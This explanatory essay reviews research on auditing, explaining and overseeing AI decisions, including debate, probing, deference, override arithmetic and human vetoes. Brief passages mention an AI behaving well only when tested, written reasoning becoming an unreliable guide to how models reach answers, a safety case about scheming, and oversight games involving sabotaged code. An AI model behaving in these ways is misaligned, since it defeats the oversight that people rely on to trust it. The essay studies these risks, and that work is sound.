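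Outside games, people may disagree about how to score a system's record. American courts have used a program called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend, and Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, cites the apparent racial bias in it that ProPublica's journalists reported in 2016. The journalists compared its scores with what defendants later did and found that, among people who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants as higher risks nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that sold it replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims can be true of the same program, so people had to decide which errors mattered before they could judge from its record whether it was fair.

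A record of decisions also doesn't show how the rejected options would have turned out. A hospital learns what happened to the patient who got the intensive-care bed, but not how he would have done without it. A system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only in the test.

### Explanations that may not explain

An AI system's explanation of a decision may have little to do with what produced it. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant and gives her low savings as the reason. Her savings may be low, but the model may have rejected her because her postcode and university together stand in for her race, a problem Ross calls "prejudice by proxy". An auditor could raise the savings figure in her application and run the model again. If it still rejects her, the explanation was at best incomplete.

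Modern language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors more to examine. But developers report that this written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how their newest models reach their answers.

Press and Golubev tested how well language models could explain Stockfish's choices. They took 100 positions from master games, each with a good move that kept a modest advantage and a weaker one that lost it. They gave each of eight models four positions from after the good move and four from after the weaker one, and asked for features that only the good positions had. The models had to write each feature as a short computer program so that the researchers could test it automatically on 24 new positions. Eight of these came after the good move, eight came after the weaker one, and eight came after the good move and a later mistake that lost the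 advantage. A feature's score was its accuracy on whichever group it handled worst.

The average scores ran from 3.1 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 17.3 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In one position, Fable 5 explained White's advantage by saying that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. This fitted the examples, but it also fitted every position where the advantage had gone. The scoring is harsh, since a feature that fails completely on one group gets zero however well it does on the others, but an explanation of White's advantage should not also fit positions where White no longer has one.

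The researchers then had each model first collect chess ideas, keeping only those that occurred more often in winning than in losing positions across a set of 200,000. With this method Fable 5 scored 29.6 per cent, the highest of the eight. Fifteen titled players compared the old and new explanations without knowing which was which. They preferred the new ones in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9, so the preference may be due to chance. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. Strong players evidently can't always recognise a good explanation by reading it. Press and Golubev say they measured whether the ideas carried over to new positions, not whether they matched Stockfish's own calculation.

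### Two systems before a human judge

Researchers call the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method for it in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose one system bases its answer on a calculation of 400 steps. Its opponent only has to name the step it disputes, and the judge can then check that step alone. This works if a wrong answer contains a flaw that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise once it is pointed out.

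*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The judges started with differing beliefs about COVID-19 and assessed factual claims about it. With debate, human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time, while language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5 per cent of the time. A government that replaced human judges with a language model because of this result would then have to find out whether it could trust the model.

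*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), a newer experiment, found a larger role for people. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028), and less confident judges gained more. When weaker language models acted as judges, debate helped in some settings and made them less accurate in others. The paper also claims that the human gain carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy went from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but with a p-value of 1.0, that rise is no evidence that it did. Even after debate, human judges were wrong about 42 per cent of the time, which is too often for their judgments to be a good basis for approving a drug.

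Both experiments had to use questions with known answers to measure accuracy. People most need debate for questions that nobody can answer independently, where the debaters may be much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who had weaker systems oversee stronger ones in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for sabotaged code and a war game. For a given difference in strength, oversight succeeded most often in the debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. The 2026 paper also cites an earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models produce answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics. Debate depends on critics improving at least as fast as answers become harder to criticise.

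### Inspecting a model's internal workings

People can inspect a network's internal activity instead of relying on what the system writes. In one method, called probing, researchers record that activity on thousands of examples. They label each example with a human concept, such as whether the king is safe in a chess position, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activity. If the formula also works on new examples, the network contains that information. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* applied probing to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The formulas could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activity, although the program had not trained on human games.

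However, a network may contain information that it doesn't use. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by pushing AlphaZero's internal activity towards a particular concept and giving it puzzles that depended on that concept. AlphaZero solved more of the puzzles with the push, and the gains were largest for the concepts that had been located most accurately. This is much better evidence that the concept affects the program's moves than a probe alone provides.

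A researcher who probes AlphaZero for king safety can learn only whether it represents king safety. If it relied on an idea that no human player had ever had, nobody would know to look for it. Similarly, an auditor can show by inspection that a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode, but it's much harder to show that the model uses nothing else she would object to. Until someone fully explains a frontier system, inspection can reveal faults but can't rule them out.

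### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut and her colleagues also searched AlphaZero for ideas that people had not labelled. The final version of their study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describes how they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with weaker lines it had considered. They represented a concept as a vector *v*, a list of weights on the numbers inside the network, and looked for the *v* with the smallest total weight ‖*v*‖₁ such that

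*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every move *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's internal activity in the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ its activity in a weaker one. The concept is thus something the preferred line has more of throughout. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of a concept and tested whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. To exclude the familiar ones, they kept only concepts that fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than one in fifty candidates passed both tests.

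Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn thirteen of these concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles and then attempted new ones. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and the researchers could describe the concepts only roughly. Out of 12 puzzles, one player improved from 0 correct to 5, another from 4 to 7 and a third from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

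In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, which tempted Black to push a pawn one step, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move meant that White could later sacrifice the queen and stand better, when the same sacrifice would otherwise have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

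The researchers call this a proof of concept, and a study of four players can't be more than that. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers had compared their AI student with one trained on random positions, but they ran no such comparison with the grandmasters. They also counted a solution as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player who had learned to imitate the program would score as well as one who understood it. Still, the result makes it less likely that everything a superhuman system knows is beyond people. The 2023 version of the study also describes a failure, in which one player rejected a pawn advance because it let Black keep extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to gaining space.

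*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which a machine has taught people something only if they can then solve problems they couldn't before. It cites a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues that came close to this. People could not reliably work out a rule from examples on their own, but they could apply it to new cases once they had the definition a machine-learning program had produced. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that language models could teach in conversation, adapting to what each person already knows. They admit that this suits high-stakes cases less well if the model might be deceptive, because people would be relying on the cooperation of the system they were trying to check.

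Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from machines better than any human. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how much the fate of each group of stones depended on the others, since one move can affect several fights at once when groups are linked. This interdependence rose over the period, peaked between 2016 and 2019, after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional, and then settled at a higher level than before. In this respect, professionals' positions are now much closer to those of a strong engine. The paper's title overstates its evidence, because the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and a historical record can't separate the influence of engines from everything else that changed. Professionals also still make more errors as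 fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low, so professionals seem to have learned to enter complicated positions faster than they have learned to handle them.

### Whether machines should explain themselves more fully than experts

Chess grandmasters often can't say how they knew a move was right, but they are still allowed to play it. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules would hold AI systems to a higher standard of transparency than people meet, and higher than necessary. Human explanations, like machine ones, can misstate the real reasons for a decision. A judge who refuses bail may sincerely cite the charge when the defendant's accent influenced her more. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that the standards may differ, but a higher one for machines is appropriate.

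Ross thinks both sides should compare machines with experts rather than ordinary people. Society expects ordinary people, but not experts, to give reasons that most others can follow. An oncologist could make her reasoning fully clear to a patient only by giving him something like her training. He can still reasonably accept her advice, because medical schools and licensing boards have verified her competence. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and other evidence could show that too.

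Ross adapts the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when laypeople may defer to experts to set three conditions for using opaque AI where it could do serious harm: neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required, transparent models can't practically do it, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. Ross accepts that these conditions would exclude many current uses. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had yet to come across a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. If she was right, the conditions may exclude almost all current uses.

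The comparison with experts is weakest on what an examination shows. A medical board can infer a candidate's abilities from a few hundred questions because it knows a lot about which abilities go together in people. A candidate who can diagnose rare cancers, for example, will also notice that a chart belongs to another patient. Nobody knows as much about which abilities go together in machines, so passing the same examination is weaker evidence of a machine's competence. Errors also spread differently. Doctors have different blind spots, so one may catch another's mistake, but hospitals that run the same model share all of its blind spots. There may also be nobody to question about a machine's result, as Heidari and Mohseni objected.

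Auditors can test machines in ways they can't test people. For example, they can submit the same loan application ten thousand times, changing only the postcode. It would be reasonable to demand the same confidence in a machine's decision as in an expert's, but to accept different evidence for it. For loans, scans and chess moves, that evidence can come largely from results. A decision about the retirement age has no results to examine yet, so a government should demand fuller reasons for it, whether the advice comes from a machine or from people.

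### Understanding as a condition of deployment

All these checks produce evidence, but somebody still has to understand what it means. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that this remains true even if machines verify their own results better than people can, because people have to understand the alternatives to decide what they want. Like Heidari and Mohseni, they would record verification and understanding separately, but so far they have worked this out only for two hypothetical cases.

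*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the people who decide whether to deploy a model. These decisions often rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Writing a good safety case used to show that the writers understood the system, but it shows much less now that AI can draft a coherent one.

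They would therefore require the decision-maker to sign a statement that she understands enough to decide, and to support it with evidence. She must understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why she faces this decision instead of an alternative. For each of these, she should be able to reason from the evidence, explain the case in her own words, predict how it would change if the facts changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Some of the tests are meant to stop her from approving a document just because it reads well. For example, she might have to defend the case without AI assistance or find the flaw in a plausible argument that a machine wrote.

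The person approving a decision doesn't have to understand everything, but she lists what she doesn't understand and states whether her decision depends on it. If she needs only the result of a safety test, she can leave its internal details to others. If the decision depends on an assumption she can't assess, she has to learn more, justify relying on someone who can assess it, or decline to decide. Others can then see where she deferred, which they couldn't tell from her signature alone.

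Four people tried the method for twelve weeks on a fictional company that builds robots to work alongside humans. Its chief executive wanted to use a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind had published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, but it covered only Google's internal use and only severe harm. An earlier review had taken severe harm to mean damage above $1 billion, while the fictional company's limit was $10 million. The team eventually changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence. While drafting the personal statements, they also found gaps in their understanding of a case they had written themselves.

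That is encouraging, but the people who developed the method also ran the trial, and nobody took the tests they devised. In a large company, the chief executive might rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what would justify the chief executive's confidence in the whole chain.

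## When it is rational to defer to a machine

A person defers when she accepts a judgement because of who or what gave it, without having followed the reasons. Philosophers disagree about what she should then do with the opinion she already had.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

In a 2012 book, Linda Zagzebski argued that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons. Suppose a walker has noticed rust on a footbridge, but an engineer who inspects bridges believes it is safe. On Zagzebski's account, the engineer's belief becomes the walker's only reason for an opinion about the bridge, and the rust no longer counts. Zagzebski adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Jäger (2022) sets out their main argument, which is about track records, in *Epistemic Authority*. If the walker always adopts the engineer's judgement, he will be wrong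 only as often as she is. If he sometimes follows his own reasons instead, he will be wrong in some cases where she was right, and his record will be worse than hers.

On the rival total evidence view, the walker adds the engineer's judgement to the reasons he already has and gives it great weight. Defenders of this view point out that authorities don't know everything. In an example Jäger discusses, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a man looks up at a clear sky and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann, who favour replacement, reply that anything the man can check just as well for himself falls outside the astronomer's authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would then also lose her authority over the man if he saw the comet where she had predicted it.

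In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this dispute to machines. He thinks some AI systems already serve their users as human authorities do, and that the track-record argument seems even stronger for them, since they can be more accurate than any expert and don't get tired. But he still rejects replacement, because he thinks the usual objections to it also become stronger. A user who knows that a system is nearly always right may assume it has considered whatever she noticed, even if it never had that information. A human expert may hesitate or contradict herself when a question is beyond her knowledge, but a machine may give no such warning. And a doctor who drops her own reasons in favour of an opaque verdict is given no other reasons to replace them.

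Lange's alternative is to defer by default to a system with a proven record, except in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to replacement than Lange's label for it suggests, because outside the four exceptions the user adopts the machine's answer whatever her own reasons were. Lange concedes that few current systems would meet his conditions for deference, though he thinks some medical imaging systems come close.

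### A doctor who disagrees

Suppose a doctor thinks that a shadow on a scan is harmless, and the hospital's system classifies it as a tumour. Half of such shadows are tumours. The system classifies 95 per cent of them correctly and the doctor 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25 per cent of cases. The reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.85 = 4.25 per cent. They therefore disagree in 18.5 per cent of cases, and the system is right in 77 per cent of those.

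On both accounts, the doctor should side with the system when they disagree, but with different levels of confidence. If its verdict replaced her reasons, she would be 95 per cent sure that the shadow was a tumour. If she added her own judgement, she would be 77 per cent sure, which is the correct figure. Replacement also gives the wrong figure when they agree, because the chance that they are both right is then 99 per cent, not 95. These differences can affect treatment, since a doctor who is 77 per cent sure has more reason to order another test before surgery than one who is 99 per cent sure.

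Now suppose the doctor remembers that the patient had an operation in the same place last year, so the shadow could be a scar. The system saw only the image. Its verdict favours a tumour by 19 to 1, so she should overrule it only if her evidence favours a scar by more than that. Her ordinary impression of a scan isn't enough, because it favours her answer by less than 6 to 1, but the earlier operation might be strong enough evidence. The total evidence view and the last of Lange's exceptions let her take it into account, but strict replacement doesn't.

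The total evidence view is therefore right about what an ideal doctor should believe. But a real doctor may overrate her own reasons, and if she does so often enough, she will make fewer mistakes by adopting every verdict the machine gives. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Jennifer Lackey rejects both "always replace" and "always add" as general policies. Which policy is better for a particular doctor depends on how often she is right when she overrules the machine.

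### When overriding helps

For yes-or-no decisions, a short formula shows the effect. Let *a* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *d* the share a reviewer overrides, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the reviewer is right. Each correct override turns an error into a right answer, which adds *dq* to the accuracy. Each mistaken one does the opposite, which subtracts *d*(1 − *q*). The final accuracy is therefore

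*a* + *dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *a* + *d*(2*q* − 1).

Overriding raises accuracy if the reviewer is right in more than half the cases she overrides. Suppose the machine is right 95 per cent of the time and makes 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who overrides 20 of them and is right in 16 corrects 16 errors and adds 4, which raises accuracy to 96.2 per cent. A reviewer who overrides 100 and is right in 40 corrects 40 errors and adds 60, which lowers it to 93 per cent. If the doctor with the scans followed her own opinion every time, she would override 18.5 per cent of the system's verdicts and be right in 23 per cent of those cases, which would lower accuracy to her own 85 per cent.

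There is also a limit on how often a reviewer can usefully override the machine. She can correct only the machine's errors, so *dq* can't exceed 1 − *a*. If she overrides more than 2(1 − *a*) of all cases, fewer than half of her overrides can be right, and she lowers accuracy. For a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, the limit is 10 per cent of cases. For one that is right 99 per cent of the time, it is 2 per cent. A hospital that knows the machine's accuracy can check this limit by counting overrides, without finding out which were correct, but staying under the limit doesn't show that the overrides help.

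Better machines leave reviewers less room for error, and may also make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that as face recognition algorithms improve, people find it harder to oversee them effectively. If the same is true of other systems, *q* will fall as *a* rises, and a reviewer who improved an older system's decisions could make a newer one's worse.

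### When one error is worse than another

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Suppose the system is right about 950 of 1,000 scans. The doctor overrules it on 100 scans it marked as clear and sends those patients for biopsies. Ten of them have cancer, and the other ninety biopsies are needless. Accuracy falls from 95 to 87 per cent. But if a missed cancer does as much harm as twenty needless biopsies, she has prevented as much harm as 200 needless biopsies would do, and caused only 90.

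Let *M* be the harm of a missed cancer, *F* the harm of a needless biopsy and *p* the chance that the patient has cancer. The doctor should order the biopsy if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). When *M* is twenty times *F*, that threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. So to overrule the system and send home a patient it has flagged, she must be more than 95 per cent sure that he is healthy.

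How often a doctor can usefully override the system also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the system misses 10 cancers in 1,000 scans. A doctor who catches all 10 can order up to 200 needless biopsies before she does more harm than good. She could then override up to 21 per cent of the system's decisions, more than twice the limit when both errors are equally bad.

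This strengthens the case for human overrides only if the system doesn't account for how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. If it estimates the chance of cancer reliably, the hospital can have it flag every scan above 5 per cent, and the doctor again needs information the system lacks to justify an override. Somebody still has to set that threshold by deciding that a missed cancer is as bad as twenty needless biopsies, and a record of accurate diagnoses can't settle that.

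### What people and machines achieve together

In 1954, long before hospitals used AI, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner reoffend, with those of simple statistical rules. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. Meehl knew that experts sometimes have good reason to overrule a formula. His example was a formula that predicts a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, when he has just broken his leg. Later research by Meehl and others suggested that clinicians see too many such exceptions.

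*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were the better judges, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

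One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. To reach 90 per cent, they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. If so, people are worst at judging when to override the AI on the tasks where deferring to it would help them most.

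These were mostly older systems, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from just 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the systems were probably weaker than those now in use.

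*Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 analysis by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, helps to explain the shortfall. It covers more than 41,000 judgements from ten older datasets on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer in 80 per cent. These averages imply that people overrode the AI in about 24 per cent of all cases and were right in about 43 per cent of those. By the formula, they lowered accuracy from 77 to about 73.5 per cent. Their override rate was well under the limit of 46 per cent, so they lost accuracy because they chose poorly which answers to reject.

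People don't necessarily defer to a system just because it is more accurate. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were deceptive, using advice from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers told them how accurate and how confident the model was. The participants were still right only 76 per cent of the time, so they must have rejected the model's answer in at least 14 per cent of cases.

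Doctors have shown the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who used a language model scored 76 per cent and those who didn't scored 74, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Beginners may gain much more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 participants in which 77.5 per cent of diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4 per cent without. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Beginners therefore have the most to gain from deferring, but may also be the least able to notice when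 they shouldn't.

Some people override algorithms well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment program's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Overriding the other 30 per cent need not lower accuracy, because such programs make many mistakes. The rearrest predictor in one of Berger's datasets was right only 67 per cent of the time. The review also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.

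Court reviewers did better still in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where they checked whether cases met a list of legal requirements. Without help they did worse than the AI on every requirement, but with its help they outperformed it on most. They also caught most of its wrong recommendations. This is a clear exception to the average result, and it shows that people who do a task worse than a machine can still review its work well.

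Accuracy also depends on how people and machines share the work. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. Based on the averages above, it would bring accuracy back to roughly 77 per cent, which the AI achieved alone. The second person would be needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

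*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) divided the work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. Overall, the AI got 87.7 per cent of the items right and individual people got 75.1 per cent. But on the items where the AI was least confident, it got only 60.5 per cent right and people got 71.3 per cent. Giving people those items and leaving the rest to the AI produced better results than using the AI alone. This also weakens Lange's claim that machines don't show doubt. However, the method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

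### Whether the machine is the better judge

All these calculations take the machine's accuracy as given. A figure of 95 per cent is an average over the test cases, and the machine may do badly on some kinds of case. Suppose it reads 97 per cent of ordinary scans correctly but only 57 per cent of unusual ones, which make up one scan in twenty. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent. If a doctor who reads 85 per cent of both kinds correctly decided all the unusual scans, overall accuracy would rise to 96.4 per cent. But she would have to recognise which scans were unusual and be as accurate on them as on ordinary ones.

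An unfamiliar situation is a reason to trust a machine's record less, but people need separate evidence that their own judgement is better. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested people and AI on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike those in the AI's training. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. An article by business consultants for Duke CE, an executive education company, gives the example of the inflation after the pandemic, which policymakers failed to anticipate. Janet Yellen, then the US Treasury secretary, later admitted she had been wrong about the risk. The article concludes that neither people nor AI predict well in such conditions.

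Some decisions, like the one about the intensive-care bed, also depend on a choice of aims, which can't be measured for accuracy. A government could rationally defer to a system's predictions about the effects of a retirement age of 70, but not to its judgment on whether longer retirements are worth higher taxes. The same article suggests asking whether a decision has a verifiable right answer before delegating it. It also notes that leaders have a motive for delegating that is unrelated to accuracy, since their own mistakes damage their careers but they can blame an algorithm's mistakes on the vendor.

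Agreement among machines can also make their judgement look more reliable than it is. If five doctors are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote will be right 97 per cent of the time. If a thousand copies of a system that is right 95 per cent of the time all give the same answer to each scan, their majority vote will still be right only 95 per cent of the time.

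Human errors aren't fully independent either. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a majority vote raised people's accuracy from 75.1 to 80.6 per cent. With independent errors, even three people would have reached about 84.5 per cent. People and machines can also share errors, because both may rely on the same literature, data and conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes. In Berger's datasets, the second person rejected only 47 per cent of the AI's wrong answers. A person's agreement with a machine therefore confirms an answer less strongly than in the scan example, where the 99 per cent figure assumed independent errors.

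The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, warned of "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He considered this a more pressing danger than superintelligence because each step towards it makes sense by itself, as people hand over arithmetic, then navigation, then diagnosis. He still thought that if a machine proved better than doctors at diagnosis, they would be morally obliged to use its results, and any doctor who defied it would risk a malpractice suit. But people tend to credit machines with more understanding than they have, and so ask them to do things beyond their abilities.

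Dennett was writing about systems he believed could not think, and "clueless" poorly describes one that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis. His warning still applies if people give such a system authority in fields where it has no record. His example of a promising diagnostic machine was IBM's Watson, which disappointed many of the hospitals that tried it. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson Health business.

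## Whether a human veto works in practice

The usual protection against giving a machine too much authority is to let it propose and leave the final say to a person. For example, a doctor on the night shift might have ten minutes to cancel a transfer that the hospital's system has booked. Her veto works only if she is free during those minutes, has information that the booking may not contain, such as how ill another patient is, and has enough skill to recognise a bad choice. She must also be willing to contradict a system that is usually right, and the porters must stop when she cancels. If each of these five conditions held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

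Diplomats have argued about such conditions since 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take the phrase to mean that people can make informed choices early enough to change what a system does, and that those choices then take effect. They concede that governments like the phrase but haven't agreed on a definition precise enough to put into law.

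### Time and information

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), explained how a veto can come too late. He argued that people might take longer to understand a machine than the machine takes to act, even if they could eventually understand every machine they build. Similarly, a driver may see a wall but hit it before he can brake.

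Wiener added that being able to stop a machine is not enough. He compared its operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. The owner of an automated bottle factory could switch it off at any moment and still go bankrupt because he learned six months too late that nobody was buying the bottles. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want.

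His argument depends on the machine's speed, not its intelligence, so it also applies to simple software. It doesn't apply when the machine can wait for a human decision. For example, parliament can take a year to debate a pension law that a system drafted in a minute. People usually decide how long a machine waits for them, and they shorten the wait when delay costs money or an enemy might act first.

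Armies have the most pressing reason to shorten human review. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, describes how AI has cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, and multiplied the number of targets. Thom Hawkins, who manages AI projects for the US Army, wrote for the Modern War Institute that commanders have less time to understand a system's logic and rarely work with anyone who has the expertise to audit it.

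In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. His sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said the army knew that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the sources are right, an officer approved every strike but had too little time to find most of the errors.

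Software companies face a similar problem, with fewer lives at risk. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to have a senior colleague sign off on changes they make with AI. Suppose a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to review a change properly and has six hours a day for reviews, so she can review 18 changes a day. If five colleagues with coding agents each submit 12 a day, she has six minutes for each, and must either hold up most of the work or approve code she hasn't properly read.

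Even a reviewer with plenty of time may see too few cases to notice that a system is failing. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. Sánchez (2026) recounts in *Augmentation or erosion?* that researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alarms were false. Doctors could dismiss any alarm, but each saw only a few patients at a time and could not calculate either figure.

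### Willingness to disagree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and his colleagues, people spent half an hour on a test track supervising a car that drove itself very reliably. The vehicle in front then pulled aside to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object while looking straight at it, apparently expecting the car to avoid it. Instructions about the system's limits and reminders to supervise it did not prevent these crashes.

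Radiologists can make the same kind of mistake. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 of them rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Real systems err far less often, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but doesn't measure how often they make this mistake in a clinic. In another experiment, doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be ordinary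 deference to advice.

People can also miss a problem because an AI failed to flag it. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain found a median of 71 per cent of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent when they worked with an AI that had missed those cancers.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning. In three experiments, a total of 1,372 people answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. Those with access to ChatGPT could consult it as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, with a short explanation either way.

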